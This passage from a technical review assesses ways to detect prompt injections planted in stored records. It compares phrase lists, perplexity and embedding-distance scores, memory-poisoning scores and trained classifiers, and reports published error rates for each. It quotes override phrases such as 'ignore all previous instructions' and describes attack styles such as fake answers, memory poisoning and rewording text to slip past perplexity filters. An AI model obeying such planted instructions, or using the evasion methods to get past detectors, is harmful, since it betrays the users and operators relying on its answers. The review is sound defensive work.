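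The team considered trained classifiers and a perplexity check of the full text, but rejected both because they would take too much computation. A rough calculation supports that decision. The archive they processed held about 200 tebibytes, or some 180 kilobytes per page, which is around 45,000 tokens. If a small classifier read 512 tokens at a time and took a hundredth of a second for each portion, it would need about 34 years on one machine, or eight months on the team's 50 parallel workers. Removing the markup first would shorten this considerably, but the whole collection took the team only about four weeks.

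The cost argument for signatures does not apply to most company databases. At the same assumed speed, one machine could run a classifier over a million support tickets of 500 tokens each in less than three hours. An operator may still prefer signatures because they are simple and easy to explain.

### How many matches were real

The search of Common Crawl produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. The researchers confirmed 12,075 of these matches, on 9,676 pages, as instructions addressed to an AI system. They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. Across all three sources, they found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 of them.

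To classify the matches, the researchers extracted 1,000 characters of context around each one and grouped those with the same phrase, surroundings and position. Two reviewers split the work. They learned the common harmless types from a random sample of 1,000 groups, applied those labels to similar cases, and inspected the rest page by page or match by match. Labelling by group made the task feasible, but an error about one group would mislabel every match in it.

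The researchers did not apply this review to matches in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page itself. They counted all of these matches as real, reasoning that such phrases have no normal use there. That is sensible for the web, but support tickets have no HTTP headers. The researchers found 5,408 header injections in Common Crawl, and subtracting these from both the matches and the confirmed cases gives a fairer estimate for ordinary text.

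| Matches included | Matches | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Common Crawl without HTTP headers | 22,452 | 6,667 | 30% |

The first figure is the least useful of the three because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages containing their phrases, and about three quarters of the results were header matches, which automatically counted as real. The 30% figure is the better guide for a phrase list run over stored text, and it implies that roughly seven in ten flags would be false.

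The harmless matches were mainly in text about prompt injection, found in tutorials, documentation, news articles and source code examples, including their comments. A furniture shop's reviews will contain little such text, but a software company's support tickets may contain a lot, because customers paste in code, forward security warnings and ask whether the product is vulnerable. Precision could therefore be well above or well below 30%, depending on the business.

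False alarms were still rare. About 10,700 pages, or roughly 9 in every million scanned, had a match but no confirmed injection. Precision was low because real injections were just as rare. If tickets behaved like web pages, a company with a million of them would have around nine false flags, which it could easily review in a morning. The same list would cause more trouble in a system that automatically blocked customers.

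Many of the 15,387 confirmed injections were also not malicious, because site owners had planted them to defend themselves. The researchers classed about 4,100 as attempts to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 as tests to expose automated visitors. The largest group, about 8,900, tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. One injection could belong to several groups. An operator would probably want to catch all of these, since a model that follows a prank instruction still gives the user a bad answer, but the number of serious attacks was much smaller than the total.

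Few of the injections came from the kind of text that fills a customer database. Site operators were responsible for 81% of those in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in content that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Comments and other user posts accounted for 220 injections, under 2%. Common Crawl also underrepresents pages behind a login, so the web figures cannot be used to estimate how often injections appear in support tickets or leads.

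### What a phrase list cannot count

Khodayari and colleagues do not report how many injections the list missed. They call their count a lower bound because the search could not find disguised instructions, unfamiliar wording or most injections in other languages. An operator who scans an old table has the same problem, since a table with none of the listed phrases can still contain injections.

The search method also affects how to interpret the patterns in the data. The 15,387 injections reduced to 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The paper suggests that defenders could gain a lot by targeting these few templates, which is true of the injections it found. But a search for known phrases will mostly find injections that copy those phrases, which also explains, at least in part, why 99% of them try to override the model's task.

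The injections that the list catches are often weak. The researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. When the models received plain text, which is how a database value usually enters a prompt, they followed the injection in 3.9% of trials, and small models followed it in 8%. Xie and colleagues found a far higher rate, but they used a different set-up and designed their attacks to work, while many site owners had simply pasted in a familiar sentence. A signature scanner may therefore remove many attacks that a good model would have ignored. It is still worth using, because it takes almost no computing time and a few per cent of a large number of attempts can do real damage.

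### Google and Forcepoint's findings

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) describes a similar scan of Common Crawl and the same difficulty with false alarms. Most of the texts found by a simple search were harmless, typically research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Google therefore used three stages. Pattern matching first selected candidate pages, using phrases such as "if you are an AI" and patterns with a gap between "ignore" and "instructions". Gemini, Google's LLM, then judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it seemed out of place in the document. Finally, people reviewed the results.

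This order suits a database too. The first stage takes little compute and discards nearly everything, so the stages that need more compute handle only a small remainder. However, the later stages can't catch what the first one misses, since Gemini only examined pages that the patterns had matched.

Many of the injections that survived the filtering were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners helpfully asked AI summaries to include relevant context. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away. Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious and found most of them crude. Several appeared to be experiments by individual site owners, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

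Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave only the relative increase, which could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or thousands of additional cases. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google's report doesn't estimate how common injections are on the web. The rise is fast enough to deserve attention, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many attacks a particular company will receive.

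In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which presents examples from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the search relied on a few familiar triggers, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM", and describes several of the ten payloads as fairly innocuous. Others were more serious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions one that contained complete details of a PayPal transaction and was meant for agents that can make payments.

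Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. The heavy reuse in the larger study fits that interpretation, but copying from public examples would produce the same pattern. Ten selected cases can't be used to estimate how many harmless pages the triggers matched, but they do confirm that people with criminal aims sometimes use the most obvious phrases, so a short list can catch some real attacks.

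### Keyword lists and ordinary business text

The web studies searched for whole phrases. A list of single words produces many more false matches, as a framework from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany illustrates. *When Prompts Become Payloads* (Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework, designed for applications where an LLM translates users' questions into SQL. It is meant to stop users from getting the LLM to write a harmful query.

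The framework has three layers. The first compares the user's question with a list of words that includes "update", "insert", "delete", "drop" and "ignore". It also looks for characters common in SQL attacks, such as quotation marks, parentheses, semicolons, equal signs and percentage signs. The second layer, a small language model trained on examples of SQL injection, checks the question for less obvious threats. The third checks the SQL that the main LLM has written, allowing only certain characters and blocking forbidden commands.

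The framework screens users' prompts and the resulting SQL, but not stored values. An instruction planted in a ticket would go unexamined because it would come back with the query results, after all three checks. The word lists are still instructive because an operator might be tempted to reuse them on stored text.

An ordinary support ticket might read, "I can't delete my old address (the update didn't work)." It contains two words from the list, two apostrophes that may count as single quotation marks, and a pair of parentheses. "Please ignore my last email" would match as well. These words are dangerous in SQL because a database executes them as commands, but a customer uses them to describe a problem. The list for the final layer would produce even more false matches on stored text because it includes "user", "password", "group", "join" and "by", which appears in almost any long English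 paragraph.

The first layer's measured false-positive rate was only 2.2%, which seems to contradict this. However, the framework labels some suspicious characters as low-risk and passes the question on, so a match doesn't always block a question. The test questions may also have been unusually simple. Motlagh and colleagues took the harmless examples for training the small model from airline-booking dialogues, and questions about flights rarely contain a semicolon or the word "delete". The false-positive rate would probably be much higher at a help desk.

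The word list contributed little even when used as intended. Alone, it detected 39% of the attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions, and none that used disguised wording or asked the model to complete a harmful text. The second and third layers together detected 95% to 100% of each type of attack, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. Adding the word list raised the false-positive rate to 4.86% without changing any detection rate.

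A signature list for stored text should therefore consist of phrases long enough to be rare in legitimate text. The operator should run the list over a few thousand old records from each column before letting it block anything. The operator can then assign a low severity to phrases that customers often use, or remove them from the list for that column. Someone has to read the matches, but the trial doesn't require any examples of attacks.

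## Statistical anomaly scores: perplexity, distance and novelty

An anomaly score measures how unusual a text is, so unlike a signature list, it needs no examples of attacks. Some scores use length and character profiles. Others measure how predictable the wording is, how far a text's meaning lies from the rest of its column, or whether it contains a name, address or claim that is new to the database. All of them assume that planted text is unusual and that genuine records are not, and both parts of that assumption are doubtful for support tickets and sales enquiries.

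### Perplexity of a whole text and of a window

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score a stored value, software runs it through a model and looks up the probability of each token that did come next. The model writes no reply, so an instruction in the text has nothing to redirect. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token given earlier tokens))

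In the delivery note "Leave it with reception", a model might give the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. If each word counts as one token, the product is 0.0025 and the formula gives a perplexity of about 4.5. This means the model's average uncertainty per word is the same as in a choice among 4.5 equally likely words. If the last word were "turbine", with a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity would rise to about 25.

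Averaging perplexity over a long text hides a short insertion. Suppose a ticket has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and someone adds 10 tokens of gibberish that would score about 3,000 alone. The whole ticket's perplexity rises only to about 25. A windowed filter splits the text into short stretches, scores each one and flags the text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. With windows of 10 tokens, the gibberish scores about 3,000 if it fills one window, and still about 245 if it falls half in one window and half in the next. However, a clean 200-token ticket now has 20 windows, any of which could cause a false alarm.

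### The first experiments

Researchers first tried using perplexity to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. In 2023, a search program could find a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, that jailbroke a model when added to a request. These strings looked like gibberish, so a language model was likely to assign them a very low probability.

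Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They generated 1,407 prompts with suffixes and compared them with 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages.

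The suffixes made the attacks long, while many of the ordinary prompts with high perplexity were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people. Those 23 had perplexity similar to ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared a perplexity filter that scored the whole text with one that scored windows of 10 tokens. They set each threshold at the highest score in a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. Both filters then caught practically every suffix. On a separate set of ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter raised false alarms on 6% and the windowed filter on 9%, averaged over five models. Jain and colleagues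 considered dropping that many ordinary requests untenable and suggested passing flagged requests to another defence.

These experiments were about gibberish that users typed into a chat. The templates by Liu and colleagues that Munirathinam used are closer to stored injections, because they are readable and sit inside the data a model has to process. They come from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which tested both kinds of filter on seven tasks. For each task, Liu and colleagues scored 100 clean samples with Llama-2-13b-chat and chose a threshold that flagged at most one of them. They then tested the filters against the strongest attack in the benchmark.

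| Task | Attacks missed, whole text | Attacks missed, windows | False alarms, whole text | False alarms, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 77% | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Correcting grammar | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 83% | 57% | 1% | 1% |
| Judging sentiment | 100% | 94% | 3% | 3% |
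| Detecting spam | 100% | 99% | 2% | 2% |
| Summarising | 97% | 75% | 2% | 2% |

The whole-text filter missed 94% of attacks on average and the windowed filter 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the injected text being well written, which keeps its perplexity in the normal range. The differences between tasks probably come from the clean samples used to set the threshold. Sentences that need correcting contain mistakes, and hate speech and spam are full of slang and odd spelling, so these samples raised the threshold above the perplexity of almost every injection. Support tickets contain similar mistakes and informal language.

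The false-alarm rate also exceeded the intended 1% in several tasks and reached 4% in one. With only 100 samples, one or two odd texts determine the threshold. An operator who wants a rate of 1% should score several thousand old records from the column.

### Why polite instructions pass and part numbers do not

Perplexity measures how unpredictable the wording is, so a polite request in good English scores low whatever it asks for. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, a 2024 paper, reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typing error raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does. The misspelt review would exceed 1,000, roughly the best simple threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data.

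Genuine records contain a lot of text that no model can predict. In "I need a replacement for KX-4471-B", nothing before the part number helps predict its digits. The same goes for surnames, house numbers and order references. If a customer starts a ticket in English and finishes it in Polish, the model assigns the switch a low probability, and a model trained mainly on English will assign low probabilities to the rest of the Polish text too. A perplexity filter can therefore pass a well-written injection and flag a genuine ticket.

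*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied a different attack and also concluded that perplexity varies so much between texts that any threshold gives many false alarms or many misses. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which planted false passages in document collections, found that a filter had to flag a large share of the clean passages to catch most of the planted ones.

### Tests since 2025

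Google DeepMind tested perplexity against indirect injections aimed at its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), which set its thresholds from 100 clean samples as Liu and colleagues had, also found that results depended on how the attacker had produced the text, especially when perplexity was measured over windows of text.

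*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 malicious documents and 100 clean ones. The malicious documents initially scored higher. When the experimenters took the filter into account, a simple change that kept the meaning lowered the perplexity to 14.4, below the clean average.

*Someone Hid It* (2026) tested an attack that alters one existing document to manipulate a search. The alteration raised the document's perplexity, but in collections of about 50,000, most altered documents still ranked below the 100 highest-scoring originals. An operator who quarantined those 100 harmless documents for review would still have missed most of the altered ones.

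Some researchers score individual tokens to find where planted text begins. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* combines each token's probability with information about its neighbours. Munirathinam's untested signal-processing design would use a Fourier transform to flag texts in which the token scores have unusually many rapid changes. Either method can find a nonsense string in the middle of a normal letter, but may miss an instruction that is as well written as the text around it. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, examine a model's internal attention instead of text statistics.

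For databases, a more promising change is to score each value against its own column. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does something similar with the event logs that computers keep. The model reads earlier entries, c, before it scores a new entry, x:

perplexity(x given c) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token given earlier tokens of x, and c)).

After reading 20 part numbers, a model would assign much lower perplexity to the next one, and much higher perplexity to a sentence, than it would without them. This should reduce false alarms in columns with a regular format. The method relies on attacks differing from normal entries in vocabulary and syntax, which is true of a paragraph among part numbers but not of a planted request among genuine requests. Processing the earlier entries also adds computing time.

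Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to detect gibberish and to check columns with a narrow range of content. On free text, it is better used to select records for a second check, since it is likely to miss most readable injections.

### Distance from the rest of the column

Perplexity does not take account of what a text is about. An embedding does so to some extent, because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. A detector can compare each value with the k values closest to it in the same column:

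nearest-neighbour score = (1/k) Σ (1 − cosine similarity to neighbour j), for j = 1 to k

As an illustration, suppose k is 3. A ticket about a late parcel might have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 to its closest neighbours, which gives a score of 0.15. A planted paragraph about other customers' email addresses might have similarities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, which gives a score of 0.55. The operator would set the threshold from the scores of old tickets, as with perplexity.

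A quicker method measures the distance to the centroid, the average of all the vectors in the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) defines this score as 1 − cosine similarity between the document and the centroid. The score suits a column with one main topic. If most tickets are about deliveries and a few are about invoices, every invoice ticket is far from the centroid. The nearest-neighbour score handles such a mixed column better, because a ticket needs only a few others like it to look normal.

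How well these scores work depends on the collection. Thornton planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site and in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The planted documents were much easier to spot in Wikipedia, because words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare there but common on a security site. Thornton puts the difference in difficulty at 13 to 62 times, but calls the detection results exploratory, and the first comparison used only nine attacks per collection. The direction of the difference is plausible, and it suggests that distance scores would be more useful to a furniture shop than to a software company.

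Thornton got the most consistent results from a score that ignores the text and uses the search log:

retrievals for sensitive questions / (retrievals for sensitive questions + retrievals for harmless questions)

A value near 1 means a document turns up almost only when someone asks about a sensitive subject, as an attacker might intend. But a genuine password policy could have the same pattern. A new row also has no score until queries have returned it a few times.

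Distance from the question does not help detect poisoned documents at query time. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that poisoned documents lie close to the question they target. Relevant documents do too, so a filter that uses only embedding vectors may mistake one for the other.

### Copies that make each other look normal

An attacker can plant several versions of a text to make it more likely that a search returns one. If the nearest-neighbour score uses k = 3 and the column contains four near-copies, each copy has three neighbours at almost no distance, so the score ranks the copies among the most ordinary values in the table. A detector has to look for suspiciously tight groups instead of isolated values to catch them.

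Two experiments from October 2026 support this. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined the documents retrieved for 900 questions, using three attacks and three datasets. For 896 questions, the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the harmless ones, and for 862, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents in a single group. GuardRAG retrieves more documents than it needs, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops the groups that look suspicious.

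Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much protection this approach gives and its drawbacks. They planted three passages for each targeted question. At least one appeared in the top five search results in 94% of cases, and all three appeared in 53%, making up most of those results.

| Defence | Attack success when a planted passage was retrieved |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
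| Two earlier defences that compare passages for consistency | 51.2% |
| Removing the dense group every time | 16.7% |
| Removing it only when a gate detects a problem | 33.1% |

Always removing the dense group lowered accuracy on clean questions by 13.6 percentage points, a heavy loss given that accuracy without any defence was only about 33%. The gated version kept accuracy at 31.5% but let through twice as many attacks. The earlier defences did worst because they choose the answer that most passages support, and the planted passages were often the majority.

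In these experiments, attackers tried to make the model give a wrong answer by planting several passages. A detector that looks for groups of similar text would miss a single planted ticket, and it could raise false alarms on genuine tickets, which often form groups. During an outage, hundreds of customers may report the same fault in nearly the same words, just when the support team most needs the assistant to read their tickets. An operator could reduce these false alarms by grouping tickets by author or internet address as well as by meaning, but the published error rates would not apply to such a detector.

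### Forcepoint's score for an agent's memories

Many agents keep a long-term memory of preferences, decisions and contacts, and consult it in later sessions. Memory poisoning means planting an entry there. The entry can be a plain false statement, with no command or odd wording, so perplexity has little to detect. In MINJA, a well-known academic attack, the attacker only sends ordinary queries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA got its entries stored more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. A paper from January 2026 objected that these tests were run under idealised conditions.

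In August 2026, Syed Hassan Faizan of Forcepoint proposed in *Beyond Prompt Injection* that software should score every memory before an agent stores it. The score adds up five signals. In Faizan's example, hidden text on a travel advisory page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and an assistant that visits the page saves the claim. A month later, a user with a cancelled flight asks for help, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

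| Signal | What raises the score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An unknown web page or anonymous document, compared with a company wiki | Not specified |
| Wording | Phrases meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| Outside contact | A domain, contact or supplier that the organisation has not encountered before | 30 |
| Contradiction | A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
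| Sensitive subject | Payments, bank details, suppliers, security contacts and similar | 20 |

If the assistant already has a different official travel provider on record, the memory naming the fake company gets 30 points for a new contact, 40 for the contradiction and 20 for supplier information. The total is 90 before any points for wording or source, although the same memory scores 70 in Faizan's sample record. Software can reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. If the new memory contradicts an old entry, the old entry stays until the user decides.

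Faizan reports no test of this score on real memories and gives no error rates. The post ends with a short Python simulation, which Faizan describes as a proof of concept. It has one hostile page and two simulated agents, neither of which contains a language model. The defended agent uses different rules from the proposal. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns and 25 if the user has not confirmed the memory, and it refuses to use a memory with 50 points or more. It does not check the source's reputation, earlier contacts or contradictions.

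The planted memory scores 100 under these rules, but the rules would also flag harmless ones. "The customer prefers contact by email" gets 25 points for the word "contact" and 25 for being unconfirmed, which is enough for the agent to refuse it. The simulation contains no harmless memories, so it could not reveal this problem.

*OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, from the software vendor Kiteworks, describes a comparable scanner with detectors for injections, leaked secrets, tampering and unusual size. Kiteworks reports a true-positive rate of 92.5% and a precision of 100%. Precision may be lower in a real memory store, where hostile entries could be much rarer.

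Gradual attacks are hard to detect with any score that rates entries one at a time. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that changed an agent's behaviour slowly, or waited for a trigger, could escape evaluations of single steps. Faizan suggests scoring memories again when the agent retrieves them, which would help if later entries have revealed a conflict.

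In a customer database, novelty scores work well for columns that rarely change. If a supplier's bank details differ from the ones on file, somebody should phone the supplier, whether the cause is an attack or a new bank. Contradictions are also easy to find in these columns, because the software only has to compare the new value with the old one. On a sales form, almost every genuine lead involves a new person, company and domain, so the signal for outside contacts would go off nearly every time. A customer who writes "from now on, please leave parcels with my neighbour" would also get 30 points for wording.

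## Trained classifiers: detectors taught on documents with planted instructions

A planted request in plain English can have ordinary length and perplexity and the same subject as the other entries in its column, so a detector has to identify it by its meaning. To train a classifier to do this, developers collect texts with and without planted instructions, label each one, and adjust a language model until its output matches the labels. The classifier can then flag wording that isn't on any list, as long as the new text is similar enough to the examples.

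### From labelled examples to a score

Most of these detectors start from a small language model that already has general training. The model turns each token of a text into a vector, and developers add a final layer that turns one of those vectors into two numbers, called logits, for "clean" and "injected". A standard formula converts the logits into a probability:

p(injected) = exp(z for injected) / (exp(z for injected) + exp(z for clean))

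With logits of 3.2 for "injected" and 1.2 for "clean", the probability of "injected" is about 0.88. During training, software calculates a loss of −log p(correct label) for each example. Here the loss is 0.13 if the text really contained an injection and 2.13 if it was clean. The software changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over thousands of examples. A chat model can do the same job without a new layer if the software compares its logits for "yes" and "no".

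Choosing the larger logit is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, but operators often need a much higher one. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a detector that outside developers adapted from a Meta model, comes with a threshold of 0.9808. The developers chose it to flag at most 2% of clean texts in their data, and they warn that the rate may be higher on other data. As with perplexity, an operator should set the threshold using old records from the column.

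Small models also have a limited window. Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, takes 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Overlapping the segments is sensible because a short instruction at a boundary then appears whole in at least one of them. The field's score should be the highest segment score, as with windowed perplexity.

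With an overlap of 128 tokens, a ticket of 1,400 tokens makes four segments, and a Salesforce description that uses all 42,000 characters makes about 28. Each segment is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold chosen on short texts will flag too many harmless long ones.

### Prompt Guard 2 and other small detectors

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are versions of DeBERTa, a family of small open models from Microsoft that process a whole passage at once and do not write replies. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes the training data as a mix of harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions for LLMs, known attacks, synthetic injections, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions.

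| Model | AUC, English | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, English | AUC, several languages | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It barely changed between versions, yet the share of attacks caught at a usable threshold rose from about a fifth to nearly all. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore a more useful measure for an operator than the AUC. Meta attributes the gain to a new training objective that penalises the model for being too confident about harmless examples. The figures come from a private test on direct jailbreaks, not stored text, so they are only a rough guide to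 how the detector would perform on a database.

Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, allowing each to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. The 86M model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M model 78.4%, while ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2% and deepset's 13.5%. As Zhong and colleagues note, both rival detectors are also DeBERTa classifiers, so the training data and objective evidently matter more than the base model, although Meta was comparing its own product with its rivals.

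Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The narrower definition is reasonable for a general product, since tickets and enquiries are full of instructions. But it may exclude Noma's Salesforce text, which read like a customer's questions.

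These classifiers cost little to run. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page lists a price of $0.03 per million tokens, so scanning a million 500-token fields would cost $15. At Meta's measured speeds, one A100 graphics processor scanning the same fields one at a time would take about 5 hours with the 22M model or 26 hours with the 86M model.

### A test on planted documents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested detectors on documents with planted instructions and then trained their own. The documents came from two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. SQuAD consists of fluent encyclopaedia passages, while TriviaQA consists of web page text with leftover titles, menus and repeated headings. The team took 900 samples from each dataset and used GPT-4o to write phishing, advertising and propaganda instructions.

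The planted instructions appear at the start, middle or end of a document and come in five styles. The first inserts only the instruction. The second adds a phrase telling the model to ignore what came before, the third adds a run of line breaks, and the fourth adds a fake answer that makes the original task look finished. The fifth combines these additions.

The team trained the models on about 19,000 other documents from each dataset, into which they planted instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary tasks for LLMs. They left 40% of the documents clean and planted an instruction at the start of 15%, in the middle of 30% and at the end of 15%. All the planted examples were in the plain style, so the models had to learn to spot any kind of instruction inside a document, without examples of criminal intent or the usual attack phrases.

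The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of style and position. The three trained models had seen only SQuAD documents.

| Detector | SQuAD attacks flagged | SQuAD clean documents flagged | TriviaQA attacks flagged | TriviaQA clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| ProtectAI | 23% | 0% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 93% | 0% | 78% | 0.2% |
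| Llama 3 8B, simply asked | 79% | 2.6% | 94% | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B, simply asked | 43% | 0.7% | 53% | 34% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 99.9% | 0% | 99% | 12% |
| Qwen2 0.5B, trained | 97% | 0% | 97% | 27% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, trained | 98% | 0% | 97% | 11% |

Llama Guard did worst, which is unsurprising because it judges whether content is harmful, and a sentence recommending a website looks harmless. Its best detection rate on any combination was 39.11%, for instructions with an "ignore" phrase at the end of a SQuAD passage. ProtectAI's detector worked much like a signature list. It caught between 23% and 80% of attacks that contained an "ignore" phrase and at most 0.33% of attacks without one. Operators who already use a phrase list would have gained little by adding the detector.

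The trained models generalised well to the four styles missing from their training data. DeBERTa, which has far fewer parameters than the chat models in the table, caught at least 92% of attacks in every combination. The planted texts were also new, so it must have learned something more general than fixed phrases.

### Clean documents from another source

The trained DeBERTa model flagged none of the 900 clean SQuAD passages but 112 of the 900 clean TriviaQA documents. At that rate, a company with a million harmless tickets would get about 124,000 false flags, enough to make quarantine impractical. This is an example of distribution shift, since the detector's training data didn't include clean text like the TriviaQA documents.

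DeBERTa and both Qwen2 models flagged fewer clean passages when the team trained them on TriviaQA and tested them on SQuAD than in the other direction. DeBERTa flagged only 0.44% of clean SQuAD passages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SQuAD's more fluent text. A detector trained on messy text may have less trouble with tidy text than the reverse, which is a good reason to include messy tickets, with forwarded emails and pasted menus, in any training set.

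Within one dataset, no trained model flagged more than 0.22% of clean documents. This false-positive rate would probably be higher on tickets, even for a detector trained on them, because nearly all tickets contain requests, which are rare in encyclopaedia passages.

The team also tried reducing the share of training documents with planted instructions, which is normally 60%. This lowered the false-alarm rate, but detection fell by more. For the smaller Qwen2 model, going from 20% to 10% even raised the false-alarm rate. Adding more clean text from the same source apparently doesn't make up for a lack of clean text from the right source.

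Low error rates in other papers call for the same caution. Munirathinam cites PromptSentinel-X, a 2026 classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5% on 465 test records, and argues that such figures are possible only because the test records resemble the training records. PIGuard, a 2025 classifier, addresses the narrower problem of false alarms on harmless text that contains words common in attacks.

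### The position of the planted text

Models trained only on instructions at the start of a document, or only on those at the end, did much worse on instructions elsewhere. Training on instructions in the middle generalized better, but Chen and colleagues still recommend training on instructions in all positions.

The position also affects how much harm a missed injection does. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B followed plain instructions in 4% of cases when they were at the start of a document and 47% when they were at the end. Training data for a database-field detector should therefore include plenty of examples with the instruction in the last sentence. However, an instruction at the end of a field won't be at the end of the prompt if the application places other rows after it.

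A detector's catch rate can vary widely with where the attack sits in a document. Prompt Guard 1 caught 86% of fake-answer attacks in the middle of TriviaQA documents but fewer than 40% at the start, a gap that an average over positions would hide.

### Removing what the detector finds

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of removing a planted instruction from a flagged document. **Segmentation** splits the document into sentences, runs the detector on each and keeps those it classifies as clean. **Extraction** uses a second model trained to copy out the planted text. Software then finds the longest stretch of text shared by the copy and the document, and deletes it from the document.

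Segmentation was more dependable. It removed 95% to 99% of instructions in every style and position with Qwen2 1.5B as the detector, and 80% to 100% with DeBERTa. DeBERTa was better than Qwen2 on whole documents but worse on single sentences, so an operator who wants to strip text should test the detector on single sentences.

Extraction with the same Qwen2 model removed at least 95% of instructions at the end of a document. For fake-answer attacks in the middle, the removal rate fell to 42%. An instruction counts as removed if it no longer appears in the document, so a partial deletion may count as a success even if the remaining words still make sense.

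The team then combined DeBERTa detection with each method and measured how often Llama 3 8B still followed instructions planted at the end of TriviaQA documents.

| Attack style | No defence | Segmentation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.9% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| With an "ignore" phrase | 69.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| With a fake answer | 75.8% | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Combined | 83.0% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

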